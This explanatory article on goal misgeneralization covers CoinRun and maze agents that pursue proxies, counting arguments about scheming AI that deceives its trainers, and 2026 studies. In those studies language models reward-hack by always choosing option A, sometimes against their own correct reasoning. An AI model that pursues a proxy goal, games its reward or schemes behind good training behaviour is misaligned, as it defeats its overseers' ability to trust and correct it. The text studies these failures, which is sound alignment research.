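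The definition refers to "some policy" rather than every policy, so a distinguishing level does not always reveal an agent that pursues the proxy. For example, a level might have two equally short routes to the right-hand end, with the coin on one of them. An agent whose only objective is to reach the end may happen to take the route with the coin and earn the maximum reward.

The two objectives also play different roles in these definitions. Suppose a level has one coin at the right-hand end and another just as close in the opposite direction. An agent that wants coins may go either way, while an agent that wants to reach the right-hand end goes right. Their behaviour can differ, but the level is non-distinguishing because going right is as good a way to get a coin as going left. Training on this level therefore doesn't penalise the proxy.

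Suppose a fraction α of the training levels are C-distinguishing and the rest are non-distinguishing. After training, the agent moves to a setting where a larger fraction, β, of the levels are C-distinguishing. The worrying case is when α is close to 0 and β is close to 1. Because real training always stops slightly short of the best possible result, Abdel Sadek and colleagues treat training as finding any policy whose average training return is within some small number ε of the maximum.

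Their Theorem 1 assumes that returns lie between 0 and 1. If α is no larger than ε, some policy comes within ε of the best training return, is optimal for the proxy in the new setting, and has average regret above βC there under the intended objective.

The proof builds the policy directly. On every level, it does something optimal for the proxy, and on each distinguishing level it picks one of the proxy's optimal policies with a regret above C. On non-distinguishing levels its regret is 0 by definition, and on the others it can't exceed 1, so

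regret in training ≤ α × 1 + (1 − α) × 0 = α ≤ ε,

regret in the new setting > β × C + (1 − β) × 0 = βC.

If 1% of training levels distinguish the objectives, a policy that follows the proxy everywhere loses at most 0.01 of its average return in training. If 90% of later levels distinguish them with C = 0.8, the same policy loses more than 0.72 on the later levels.

A loss of 0.01 is easy to overlook while an agent is still learning to play. An agent killed by enemies on one level in twenty loses about five times as much return from those deaths as from its wrong objective. The 0.01 is also an average, so it doesn't show that the agent may lose everything on the few levels where the coin lies elsewhere. To give those losses more weight, Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose a training method that concentrates on the levels with the highest regret.

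Theorem 1 proves that such a policy exists, but not that training will find it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues say that they do not model inductive bias. Their set of policies includes every rule, even one that treats each level as a separate problem. A neural network uses the same parameters on all levels, so training on one coin in an unusual place may change how it responds to coins in general. In one CoinRun experiment by Langosco and colleagues, placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels made goal misgeneralization much rarer.

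Because a policy can treat each level separately, even the best possible training return does not determine what the agent will do on new levels. If the agent achieved exactly that return, it would have to collect the coin on every training level, including those that distinguish the coin from the right-hand end. It could still head for the right-hand end on every level it had never seen, without changing its training return.

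### How closely this resembles inverse reinforcement learning

Langosco and colleagues compare the ambiguity to experimental unidentifiability, the kind that an observer can remove by watching an agent in other environments. They say goal misgeneralization can arise when the agent meets the situations that would distinguish its objective from the intended one only after training. The harmless kind of ambiguity also has a counterpart, since a designer would have no reason to mind if an agent came to pursue twice the intended reward.

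Hubinger and colleagues had made the connection to Amin and Singh's paper three years earlier, but called the two problems only partially analogous. Both involve picking out the correct objective from limited data. The table lists the differences, with a separate column for someone who studies an agent after training.

| | Inverse reinforcement learning | Training an agent | Studying a trained agent |
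|---|---|---|---|
| What is known | The environment and the agent's behaviour | The intended reward function and the training levels | The intended reward function and the agent's behaviour on some levels |
| What is unknown | The agent's reward function | What the agent will do on other levels | The objective the agent appears to pursue |
| Who infers it | An observer | Nobody; an algorithm adjusts a policy | The designer or an independent tester |

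In IRL, the agent already has a reward function, and an inference about it can be right or wrong. In ordinary reinforcement learning, there is no agent before training. The rewards help create one, and the ambiguity is about which agent training will produce.

Ordinary and inverse reinforcement learning also start from different data. A learning algorithm can separate the corridor rewards (0, 0, 1) and (0, 0.9, 1), which look the same to an observer of an optimal agent, because it receives either 0 or 0.9 each time the agent lands on the middle square. It also receives rewards for the bad moves the agent tries while learning, which an observer of an expert never sees. Many reward functions that an observer would confuse are therefore easy to tell apart in training. Training cannot separate two reward functions if the features they reward coincide on every step the agent takes, as the coin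 and the right-hand end do.

But training may not use a difference that shows up in the rewards. Hubinger and colleagues show this with a button that turns on a lamp ten seconds after someone presses it. Nothing else in the training environment turns on the lamp, and the agent's reward depends only on the light. One agent might want the lamp on, and another might want to press the button. Both press it as often as they can, so nobody could tell them apart by watching.

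The rewards do distinguish the two objectives. They arrive ten seconds after each press, when the lamp comes on, so they must be for the light. Yet a training algorithm that selects policies by their return has no use for this clue. If one step takes a second and γ = 0.9, and the lamp pays the same for each press that a button-lover would get for pressing, then

return for light = 0.9¹⁰ × return for presses,

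or about 35% of it. The delay shrinks every policy's return by the same factor and leaves their ranking alone. The two agents also act identically, so they earn the same rewards at the same times, and the algorithm has no ground for preferring either.

A system built differently could use the clue. Hubinger and colleagues consider a program with a hand-written planner and a separate model that learns to predict the reward at each moment. A model that predicted a reward at the press would be wrong twice, first when no reward came and again ten seconds later when one did. Training would correct the model even though its mistake led to good behaviour. This does not help with the coin and the right-hand end, where the reward comes at the same moment under both explanations. Hubinger and colleagues also warn that a learned model of the reward can still be wrong in situations unlike those it was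 trained on.

The example also shows that predicting what training will produce is a separate problem from identifying the resulting agent's objective by observation. If a network's inductive bias strongly favours coins, training will almost always produce an agent whose objective is the coin, but an observer who sees the agent only on training levels still can't tell that it is. In another case, nobody could predict the objective because it depends entirely on the random numbers at the start of training. A tester might still learn a good deal about it in a minute by placing one coin in the middle of a level.

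Hubinger and colleagues suggest that whatever resolves the ambiguity in trained agents will probably resemble the solutions for IRL, and they mention Amin and Singh's idea of choosing the environments in which the agent is observed. In IRL, a new environment only gives the observer more evidence, because the agent's reward function stays the same. Adding that environment to an agent's training, however, can change what the agent pursues. If the designer saves it for a test instead, the result is evidence about an agent that already exists. Interpreting that test is an IRL problem, so it again depends on what the observer may assume about how the agent chooses.

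### Whether a trained agent has an objective

The argument is about policies that pursue an objective, but training produces a network that turns what is on the screen into button presses. The methods that researchers used for CoinRun change the network's parameters after a reward so that whatever calculation led to it is more likely to happen again. After enough rewards, the network may have a set of habits, such as jumping at gaps and drifting to the right, none of which amounts to an objective. If so, it may be a mistake to ask whether the agent's objective is the coin or the end of the level.

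The argument is consistent with part of this objection, that an agent trained by reward need not pursue reward. Selecting agents for high reward selects them just as strongly for anything that always accompanies it, so an agent can learn to pursue the end of the level instead of the coin.

The number that records the reward is also correlated with the coin. An agent that wanted only to make that number large would collect coins in training, exactly like one that wanted coins. A designer can separate the coin from the right-hand end by moving the coin, but can't use reward to train an agent not to pursue the recorded number. On any level where that number no longer depended on the coin, the algorithm would still receive the number and strengthen whatever had produced it. Rewarding the agent on other levels therefore can't rule out this objective, though that doesn't make it likely.

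The more serious part of the objection is that the agent may have no goal. Langosco and colleagues avoid this difficulty by defining the behavioural objective as the reward function that an agent appears, from its behaviour, to optimise. Shah and colleagues likewise call an agent's behaviour consistent with a goal if the agent performs the corresponding task well without further training. They say this requires neither an internal representation of the goal nor a desire to reach it.

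Hubinger and colleagues define the behavioural objective as whatever perfect IRL would recover, which may be too broad a definition. They observe that even a bottle cap has such an objective, with a reward of 1 for doing what it does and 0 for anything else. This reward fits the bottle cap's behaviour perfectly but predicts nothing, as with Armstrong and Mindermann's agent that is rewarded for doing exactly what it does. The claim that an agent has an objective therefore needs some further test to be meaningful.

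Langosco and colleagues adopt a test that Orseau and colleagues had devised. It computes the probability of the observed behaviour in two ways. One calculation supposes that an agent is pursuing some reward function R, and averages over reward functions:

p(behaviour, if an agent) = Σ p(behaviour | R) × weight of R.

The other assumes a device, which is a fixed policy with no goal, and averages over devices in the same way. If the behaviour is more probable assuming an agent than assuming a device, and the return in the new setting is low, the result counts as goal misgeneralization. The bottle cap's reward does not invalidate the test if that reward has little or no weight.

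Langosco and colleagues tried this test on a small grid where each candidate reward function rewards reaching one particular square. One policy walked to the goal's old position, and the test classified it as an agent. Another had memorised one route and moved at random everywhere else, and the test classified it as a device. They concede that in a larger environment, sensible weights are hard to choose and the calculation soon becomes impossible to finish. The weights are also another assumption of the kind IRL always needs.

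Shah and colleagues add the requirement that the agent be capable of the intended task in the new setting, which they provisionally take to mean that it could learn the task there quickly compared with learning from scratch. The CoinRun agent, for example, might run past a coin in the middle of a level because it can't recognise one without a wall behind it. They would say that its goal had misgeneralized if a little extra training were enough to make it collect coins anywhere, but would call this a failure of capability if it had to learn almost from scratch.

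A sceptic can drop the word "objective" and keep the argument. Two policies act alike on the training levels, so the rewards there cannot distinguish them, but elsewhere one goes to the coin and the other to the right-hand end. Talking about objectives helps with prediction. Somebody who thinks that the agent is trying to reach the end can predict what it will do on a level with a new layout, new enemies and three coins, which they couldn't do from a list of its past moves alone. If those predictions keep failing, the agent probably had only habits. Talking about objectives also helps to distinguish failures with different consequences. An agent that breaks down on a new level can cause an accident, but Langosco and colleagues point out that one that keeps its skills can use them to reach whatever states its objective favours, however bad.

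Hubinger and colleagues are mainly interested in a stronger possibility, which they call a mesa-optimizer: a trained network that itself searches through possible actions or plans for ones that score well on an objective it represents internally. Whether a network is a mesa-optimizer depends on its internal structure, not just its behaviour. Langosco and colleagues say that goal misgeneralization can happen without such a search, and that their experiments do not demonstrate one.

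### From "many objectives fit" to "the learned one is probably wrong"

The reward leaves the agent's objective open, and Hubinger and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion about mesa-optimizers. They argue that when the training environment can't separate a wide variety of objectives, there are many more ways to pursue a wrong objective than the right one, so most mesa-optimizers that do well in training will have a wrong one.

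This is a counting argument. The online essay *counting arguments in ai safety* gives the general pattern: if there are many more Xs than Ys to draw from, and no strong reason to expect a Y, an X is much more likely. The conclusion depends on whether the second condition holds and on what one counts.

In the CoinRun example, the proportion of objectives that count as right depends on how we count them. If all pairs of non-negative weights that add up to 1 are treated as equally likely, about 55% of them send the agent to the coin on the level in the table, because a coin weight above 0.448 is enough. If we list named objectives instead, such as the coin, the end and the wall, one in three is right. If we insist on the exact weights (1, 0), the proportion is zero. The network and its training are the same in all three cases. None of these proportions is the probability that training will produce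 an agent that goes to the coin, because training does not work by drawing weights or named objectives from these sets.

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, criticise a counting argument from a report on scheming by the AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith. A scheming AI system plans to gain power and pursue its own ends while deceiving people into thinking it shares their interests. According to the argument, a schemer can have almost any goal, since nearly every goal gives it a reason to behave well until training is over. A system that isn't scheming needs a much more specific goal to do well, so there are more possible schemers than non-schemers.

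Belrose and Pope reply that the same reasoning, applied to ordinary machine learning, would lead us to expect trained networks to be useless on data they have not seen. Fitting the training examples does not constrain a function's answers on new ones, so the great majority of functions that fit give wrong answers there. In practice, trained networks often do well on new data of the same kind, so training must be much more likely to produce some of these functions than others.

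This is a good reason not to treat every objective that fits as equally likely, but it is weaker evidence that training will find the right one. Doing well on new data of the same kind means playing new CoinRun levels with the coin at the end, which an agent can do whether its objective is to reach the coin or the end of the level. Networks may avoid wild guesses because they tend to learn simple rules, and "go right" is a simple rule.

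Carlsmith separates a strict version of the argument from a looser one. In the strict version, the larger number of schemers is a reason to expect that training will select one. This assumes that every goal has a close to equal chance of being selected, which is easy to dispute. In the looser version, there seem to be many ways for a system to end up scheming and still do well in training, so the possibility deserves real weight unless somebody can explain why training would avoid it. Carlsmith relies mainly on the looser version, which is harder to refute because it claims less. But there are also many ways for a network to fail on new data, and researchers learned that training usually avoids them largely by trying it, before anybody had a full explanation. The lack of an explanation for why training would avoid scheming is therefore weak evidence that it won't.

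For the same reason, counting cannot show that a trained agent is probably safe or probably unsafe. It can show that if an agent has the right objective, something besides its good results in training must have caused that. Judging whether such a cause exists requires knowing what a particular kind of network learns easily.

Langosco and colleagues expect inductive bias to favour proxies in many cases. A proxy may depend on simpler features than the intended objective, or it may give reward more often, so the agent has more to learn from. Hubinger and colleagues add that pursuing a proxy can save computation. For example, a child who dislikes pain can avoid stubbing a toe without working out that doing so would slightly reduce its chances of having children twenty years later, which a child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to do.

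Hubinger and colleagues also argue that because so many wrong objectives fit, some of them will usually be simpler than the right one. This argument still involves counting, but it assumes only that training favours simplicity, not that every objective is equally likely. It is stronger when the intended objective is complicated. "Collect the coin" is about as simple as any competing rule, so the result could plausibly go either way and only an experiment can decide. Leaving many descendants is a far more complicated aim than eating when hungry, so the simpler rule has a clear advantage in that case.

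## Experiments in which agents learned a correlated feature

Langosco and colleagues tested whether agents trained in CoinRun would go to the coin or to the end of the level, and ran similar experiments in three other games. They adapted all four from Procgen, a collection of simple arcade games designed to encourage agents to learn skills that carry over to new levels. A program generates every level, and the agent sees only the pixels on the screen. Langosco and colleagues normally trained the agent for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels. They then changed one feature of the levels and recorded what the agent did without further training.

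### Four games

| Game and source of reward | Training levels | Test levels | What the agents did in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun: reach the coin | Coin always at the right-hand end | Coin in a random place within reach | Ran to the right-hand end, generally past the coin |
| First maze: reach the cheese | Cheese always in the upper right corner | Cheese in a random place | Went to the upper right corner |
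| Second maze: reach the yellow diagonal line | Line in a random place | A yellow gem and a red diagonal line | Went to the gem 89% of the time |
| Keys and chests: open chests, each of which uses up a key | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Went out of their way to collect every key before opening the last chest |

In CoinRun and the first maze, an object always had the same position during training, so the correlation was perfect. On the new levels, the agents still got past the enemies and found their way through the maze, but they went to the wrong place. The coin may still have had some influence on the CoinRun agents, because they missed it less often than an agent that could not see coins would have.

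The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still uses the coin experiment to explain goal misgeneralization, and describes the agent as going to where the coin used to be. Langosco and colleagues drew a slightly different conclusion, that the agent had learned to move right, because it kept going when they let it walk through the wall at the end.

In the second maze, the line appeared somewhere new on every level, so the agent could not learn to seek a fixed position instead. The line's colour and shape, however, were perfectly correlated. The 89% figure comes from 102 trials and excludes cases where the agent had to cross the red line to reach the gem. Unlike in CoinRun, the training reward does not determine which choice is right in this test. A coin in CoinRun is worth 10 wherever it lies, but the maze agent was rewarded for yellow lines, and neither object in the test is one. Choosing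 the gem is therefore goal misgeneralization only if the designer wanted the agent to seek lines.

In keys and chests, collecting keys was imperfectly correlated with reward. Picking up a key brings no reward, but the agent needs one for every chest. The best strategy therefore includes collecting every key when there are 3 keys and 6 chests. With 6 keys and 3 chests, half the keys are useless and fetching them only delays the remaining rewards, but the agents still fetched them. Occasionally an agent even tried to reach the pictures in the corner of the screen that show the keys it had already collected, and spent the rest of the level on this, leaving chests unopened.

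A low return in the test could also mean that an agent had lost its skills. Abdel Sadek and colleagues checked for this when they studied keys and chests again. They scored their trained agents on ordinary levels, and on the proxy objective in levels that distinguish it from the real one. The agents did well on both measures even where their real return was poor, except when they had trained only on distinguishing levels, so that ordinary ones were unfamiliar.

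### Correct feedback that did not help

Shah and colleagues looked for the same failure outside these games. In one of their examples, another team had trained an agent to visit coloured spheres in a particular order in a three-dimensional world. The order changed each time, and the agent received a reward for each correct visit and a penalty for each wrong one. During training, it sometimes had a partner that already knew the order. The agent learned to follow this partner and to remember the order after the partner disappeared.

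Shah and colleagues then gave the agent a partner that always visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed it from sphere to sphere and collected one penalty after another. An agent that moved at random would have done much better, usually ending with a total of 0 or 1. For comparison, they turned the agent's view upside down. The agent got stuck near the top of the map, a loss of skill that did much less damage.

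The reward was correct throughout, and the agent's input included its latest reward. In training, however, the partner always visited the spheres in the correct order, so following it never led to a penalty from which the agent could learn to distrust it. During the test the agent did receive penalties, but its network was no longer being updated. It could have reacted to them only if it had already learned a rule such as "stop following a partner who leads you to penalties". Training had also included a side task of predicting the partner's position, which may have made following the partner easier than interpreting the rewards.

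In the second example, Shah and colleagues prompted Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, without training it for the task. The prompt contained ten sample dialogues in which a computer evaluates expressions such as *x* + *y* − 3 after asking the user for the unknown values. Each sample had exactly two unknowns. Gopher handled new expressions with one or three unknowns well, but it asked a pointless question when there were none. Given 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?" and answered 8 only after the user replied.

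All ten examples were correct, but each contained at least one question, so "ask for whatever is unknown" and "ask something before answering" fit them equally well. The prompt also included an instruction to give the value of the expression once all the variables were known. A written instruction can distinguish between two objectives that fit the same examples, but here Gopher's answers followed the pattern in the examples.

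In two small grid worlds, the feedback did contain some information about the right objective. One agent earned 1 for each apple and lost 1 whenever a monster caught it, and it could pick up shields that destroyed monsters. Shah and colleagues trained it in episodes of 25 steps, when monsters were nearly always present and shields were worth having. In a test of 200 steps, it often destroyed all the monsters early and kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. It had never received a reward for a shield, so the rewards distinguished the two objectives, as they did with keys and chests. But an agent that always preferred shields would still have done well in 25 steps. The trained agent was more interested in shields than an agent trained on long episodes, but less than one that always preferred them.

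In the other grid world, the agent earned reward by chopping down trees, which grew back more slowly when few were left. It never stopped learning, and nobody changed the environment. While the agent was clumsy, chopping faster always earned more reward. Once it became skilled, it cut down every tree in most copies of the world, then earned almost no reward for a long period before it learned to leave some standing. In a version where trees could not grow back once all were gone, they never recovered. The agent's own improvement had led it into a situation where the two objectives required different behaviour.

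### What decides which feature wins

The results from the four games fit Langosco and colleagues' expectation that agents tend to learn proxies that are simpler or more often rewarded. An agent can move right without recognising anything on the screen, and it must pick up keys at least as often as it opens chests. But the experiments never varied simplicity or frequency alone, so they do not test this expectation, and other explanations remain possible.

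Agents may also learn one feature over another because the network can detect it much more easily, even when both predict the reward equally well. Each pixel's values give its colour, for instance, but the network has to combine several pixels to detect a shape. This would explain why agents in the second maze preferred a yellow gem to a red line.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, investigated that preference by training more than 1,000 agents and testing them in over 10 million episodes. They found a problem with the original experiment. The game shrinks each picture from 512 × 512 pixels to 64 × 64 before the agent receives it. In a sample of 100 levels, this made the line disappear completely about half the time, and the gem only about a fifth of the time. An agent that went to the gem may therefore have been unable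 to see the red line.

They built a simpler version with small mazes, no dead ends and objects in pure colours that always stayed visible. Training an agent took about 40 minutes instead of 40 hours, so they could repeat the experiment many times. They first trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, changing only the random seed, which determines the network's starting parameters and the selection of training levels. Each agent then faced the same 1,000 test levels. A trained agent needed about 4 steps to reach an object, while one moving at random needed 96, so it was easy to tell whether an agent had kept its skills.

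Most of the 100 agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, as in the original experiment. A few were just as skilful but had no preference. When Ramanauskas and Şimşek replaced the red line with a green one, many agents preferred the line, while others still preferred the gem. If agents trained on yellow always chose by colour rather than shape, changing the line from red to green should not have affected their preference.

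The explanation they propose depends on how a computer represents colour. Each pixel consists of three numbers, for the amounts of red, green and blue light. Yellow has the maximum of red and green and no blue. An agent can therefore find a yellow line by looking only at the red numbers or only at the green ones, and nothing in training favours either. Against a black background, the objects in the test then look like this:

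| Numbers the agent relies on | Yellow gem | Red line | Green line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Visible | Visible | Invisible |
| Green | Visible | Invisible | Visible |

An agent that relies on the green channel will choose the yellow gem over the red line because it can't see the red line. To a person, this looks like a preference for colour over shape. If the red line is replaced with a green one, the same agent can see both objects and may well choose the line, which looks like a preference for shape.

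The background textures in the first set of mazes were unevenly coloured, which could explain why the red and green lines gave such different results. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained another 100 agents against black backgrounds, and the results for the two lines were much more alike. Given a red line and a green line together, roughly equal numbers of agents preferred each, and many had no strong preference. If the explanation is right, the agents that prefer green lines to red ones should also be those that prefer the yellow gem to the red line. Preferences in the first test predicted preferences in the second, and accounted for 56% of the variation between agents. Ramanauskas and Şimşek had expected a closer match, and concluded that something else also affected the agents' preferences. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, as though it had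 learned about both colour and shape.

Another result contradicts their explanation more directly. They trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background, where the line was detectable only from the pixels' red values. Because there was only one way to detect the line, they expected no goal misgeneralization. But when they offered these agents a yellow line and a red gem, about half went for each, which they say they cannot explain.

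The study still shows how much chance can affect the outcome. Langosco and colleagues saw the same behaviour with every random seed they used, so in CoinRun the learning method seems to consistently favour moving right. With the yellow line, the choice between red and green was close to a tie, and the random seed determined the result. Someone who had trained only one agent and tested it on a green line could have concluded that such agents pursue colour or that they pursue shape, depending on the seed.

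Some outcomes were also very rare. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line, which contains red, green and blue, and tested them on 11 pairs of objects. Only one agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. Another did worse than random movement when both objects were lines in pure red, green or blue. Two did not prefer the white line to a yellow one, apparently because they ignored blue. Each preference was measured over 1,000 levels, so a strong one is unlikely to be a measurement fluke, although some odd results are to be expected among this many, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek dismiss one of theirs as probably a statistical accident. A developer who trains a single large model can't know whether it is one of the unusual ones.

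Researchers had already found the same pattern in supervised learning, where a model learns from examples with correct answers. Ramanauskas and Şimşek cite work by D'Amour and colleagues, who retrained models, changing only the random seed. The new models did equally well on ordinary test data but differently on unfamiliar kinds of data. D'Amour and colleagues call this underspecification, because the training data and the usual test do not determine which of these models the developer will get. In the maze, the agents stay just as skilful, but the object they go to varies.

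Ramanauskas and Şimşek raise the possibility that a 5 × 5 maze may be too simple to reveal how agents learn about shape, and they expect more complex agents to show real preferences between colour and shape. The effect also depends on pure colours, which photographs rarely contain.

### Language models trained on ambiguous data

A language model learns a great deal from text before it is trained on a particular task, so it might learn the intended objective even when the task data fit another one equally well. Two experiments from 2026 tested this with data that fit two rules.

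Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026), in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, built a close counterpart to CoinRun from school maths questions. They turned 1,266 questions into multiple-choice form, each with three wrong answers based on common mistakes, and trained models on them with reinforcement learning. In one version the correct answer was always option A. In the comparison version they shuffled the options. The models earned reward for choosing the correct option and for using the right format. Every reward was accurate, but in the first version a model could earn the full reward by always choosing A.

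They then tested the models on 135 new questions with shuffled options, where always choosing A gets about a quarter right. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model, scored about 67% after training on shuffled options. After training in which A was always correct, it scored about 26% and chose A on 99% of the questions. The larger Llama 3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 82% to 31%, and its share of A answers rose from 26% to 94%. The larger Qwen2.5 models kept most of their accuracy and rarely used the shortcut.

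The Llama result shows that size alone does not explain the difference. Some models chose A even after working out the right answer. In one question about the prices of juice boxes, Qwen2.5-3B correctly calculated a difference of 2 dollars, which was option D, but answered A. Mishra and colleagues counted such cases with an automatic check of whether the last number in the model's reasoning was correct, and separately with a second language model that judged whether the reasoning supported the correct solution. The table gives the share of test questions on which the reasoning was right but the chosen option was wrong.

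| Model | Number check, shuffled training | Number check, always-A training | Judge, shuffled training | Judge, always-A training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.2% | 29% | 11% | 43% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0% | 19% | 6% | 66% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.2% | 2% | 3% | 5% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 0.5% | 16% | 2% | 29% |

The two methods give very different estimates of how often this happened, especially for Qwen2.5-3B, but both show a large increase in the three models that took the shortcut. These models had kept at least some of their ability to do the maths, much as the CoinRun agents kept their ability to dodge enemies.

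The model also favoured option A on other subjects. On 50 general knowledge questions, Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A 72% to 80% of the time, compared with 24% to 32% after shuffled training. Mishra and colleagues also asked it to choose between earning money by killing people and earning it through honest work. It picked killing in 84% of 50 attempts when that was option A, and never when it was option B. This was a single prompt, but swapping the options shows that the model was responding to the answer's position, not its content.

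A model needs no skill to choose A every time, however, and doesn't use its maths to do so, whereas the CoinRun agent used its skills to reach the end of the level. The experiment shows that ambiguous rewards can affect language models as they affect game-playing agents, but it is weaker evidence that a language model will competently pursue the wrong goal.

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which models played a clerk who assigns trading voyages to crews in an invented world. The clerk could follow either of two rules. One was to pick the cheapest crew. The other was a charter that never mentions cost. It excludes crews that lack the necessary skill or have sailed too often that week, then gives priority to the remaining crew with the fewest voyages that year, with further rules for ties. Both rules took some skill to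 follow. Baines and colleagues trained the models on 8,192 examples in which both rules picked the same crew. The models learned to reproduce the answers they were shown, without any reward. They were then tested on cases where the two rules disagreed.

Before this stage, some models had been trained on invented documents about clerks who follow the charter, some on invented documents about clerks who maximise profit, and a control group on unrelated text. GLM-4.5-Air, the largest model, followed the charter in 90% of the test cases after training on the charter documents, and picked the cheapest crew in 92% after training on the profit documents. Both versions were trained on the same 8,192 examples, so the difference came from the earlier documents.

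The control versions of two smaller models, Gemma 3 4B and 12B, were trained on the same ambiguous examples but without such documents. They picked the cheapest crew in 62% to 84% of the test cases and the charter's choice in only 9% to 29%. A preference for simple rules would explain this, since finding the lowest price takes one comparison and applying the charter takes several. But the models may also have favoured saving money because it is a far more familiar aim in ordinary text than following an invented charter, and the experiment can't distinguish between these two explanations.

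The charter documents had no noticeable effect on Gemma 3 4B. With the 12B model, the largest set of documents raised the share of charter choices from 22% to 65%, but only to 37% when Baines and colleagues left out the documents with worked examples. Some of the effect may therefore come from practice in applying the charter rather than from a lasting preference for it.

The preference was also fragile. When 164 of the 8,192 examples (2%) favoured the cheapest crew over the charter's choice, the version of GLM-4.5-Air that had read about the charter followed it in 13% of test cases, down from 90%. It still described and endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as before. The reverse change had a smaller effect, reducing choices of the cheapest crew from 92% to 46%.

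The effect of reading about the charter also depended on the training method. Baines and colleagues repeated the ambiguous task with another model, Gemma 4 26B. When the model learned by copying the examples, reading about the charter raised its share of charter choices by 34 points over the control. When it learned by reinforcement learning, without writing out its reasoning, the difference was only 8 points, and both it and the control mostly picked the cheapest crew. In a variant where it did write out its reasoning, it sometimes quoted the charter word for word and then picked the cheapest crew. Baines and colleagues could not tell whether it had forgotten some of the rules or was ignoring them.

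OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* gives another reason to doubt that the documents a model is trained on early will determine what it pursues. OpenAI trained a model on documents about misbehaving AI systems and found that the effects tended to disappear after further training in reasoning. The study did not use ambiguous examples, so it doesn't show which of two rules the model would have learned from them.

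Like the agents in the games, a language model can therefore learn the unintended rule when its training data fit two rules, and still keep much of its ability. Which rule it learns is harder to predict than in CoinRun, because it depends on the model, the text it has been given and the training method. Most of Baines and colleagues' results come from one training run per condition, and Mishra and colleagues used three random seeds. Given the results from the study of 100 differently seeded agents, neither is enough to rule out unusual runs.

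### How common the failure is

In nearly all these experiments, the researchers created the correlation on purpose. The experiments therefore show that training can produce an agent with the wrong objective, but not how often this happens unintentionally. Shah and colleagues say this about many of their own examples. The agent that followed its partner is an exception, because nobody had designed its training to produce this failure. The team that trained it had already noted that it tended to follow misleading partners and had suggested a remedy.

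Shah and colleagues' other possible example from ordinary practice is InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained to be helpful, truthful and harmless. When asked how to steal from a grocery store, it gave detailed advice. Its training may have contained mostly innocent questions, so that "give an informative answer" and "give an informative answer if it does no harm" fitted the data equally well. But OpenAI had told the people who rated its answers to put helpfulness first, so they may have rewarded harmful answers too, in which case the feedback itself was at fault.

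The experiments also do not reveal an agent's objective directly. The researchers proposed an objective that fitted what the agent did in the test, but other objectives often fitted as well. Many of the maze agents had no strong preference for either object, and the agent with the shields was somewhere between two objectives. Saying that such an agent learned one feature instead of another overstates how clear the result was.

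Shah and colleagues suggest a more systematic way to measure how common the failure is. Every training environment has many features that never change, such as the position of the coin. Researchers could vary these features one at a time after training, measure what proportion of the changes lead the agent to pursue the wrong goal, and see whether that proportion rises or falls as models get larger.

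## Changing the training so that the objectives come apart

If the coin is at the right-hand end of every training level, the obvious remedy is to move it in some of them. Langosco and colleagues trained CoinRun agents with the coin placed randomly in different shares of the levels. Changing 2% of the levels made the agents miss the coin and run on to the end far less often, and larger shares helped more. The researchers tested no share between 0 and 2%, so a smaller one might also have worked.

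The reward program already contained the missing information. It gave a reward for touching the coin and none for reaching the wall, but on the original levels the agent could not do one without the other.

Changing the training in this way resembles Amin and Singh's method of watching an agent in environments chosen to distinguish between the reward functions that still fit its behaviour. Their observer learns from the agent's choices, but a training algorithm learns from the reward that follows them, so the designer needs both a level that separates the objectives and a correct reward on that level.

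### How many levels, and which ones

Moving the goal a short distance during training may not be enough to separate the objectives. In their first maze, Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region in the upper right corner and varied the size of the region. The agents kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large. Moving the cheese rules out a strategy of going only to the exact corner, but an agent that heads for the corner and picks up any cheese it finds nearby loses little reward when the cheese is three squares away.

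CoinRun required less variation in training. When Shah and colleagues scattered the coins over the rightmost 20% of each training level, the agent learned to collect coins anywhere in a level.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues measured the required share of distinguishing levels in three small grid worlds where a mouse moves through a maze. Distinguishing levels are those in which pursuing the proxy can reduce return. They varied the share from 0.001% to 10%. The standard method, domain randomization, draws every training level at random from a fixed mix.

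| Grid world | Intended objective | Proxy objective | Share that domain randomization needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top left corner | About 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | About 1% |
| Keys and chests | Open chests | Collect keys | About 10% |

With smaller shares, the agents still did well on ordinary levels but pursued the proxy on the distinguishing ones. Much longer training slightly lowered the required share in the world with the dish. The 2% that was enough in CoinRun is therefore not always enough.

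A designer who already suspects a proxy can easily make one level in ten distinguish it from the intended objective. A proxy nobody has thought of is harder to deal with. Levels that expose it may appear by chance, but perhaps only once in ten thousand levels, and domain randomization gives them no extra weight.

### Letting an adversary choose the levels

Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose training against an adversary, a second process that chooses levels to make the agent's regret (its shortfall from the best return) as large as possible. Training repeats four steps:

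1. The agent plays a range of levels.
2. The adversary estimates its regret on each.
3. The adversary fills the training set with the levels where regret is highest.
4. The agent trains on those levels, which lowers its regret there, and the adversary looks for new ones.

Suppose the agent always runs to the right-hand end. Its regret is 0 on ordinary levels and 1 on levels where this makes it miss the coin, so the adversary chooses the latter. Those levels stay in the training set until the agent goes to the coin. The proxy doesn't have to be specified, because the adversary selects levels only by lost return.

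This procedure seeks the policy whose largest expected regret, over all mixes of levels, is as small as possible. This objective, called minimax expected regret, can select a different policy from ordinary training. For example, 1% of training levels might have a moved coin, and the choice might be between a skilled agent that heads for the end of the level and a clumsier one that pursues the coin but dies on one level in twenty.

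| Policy | Regret, ordinary levels | Regret, moved coin | Average regret in training | Largest regret |
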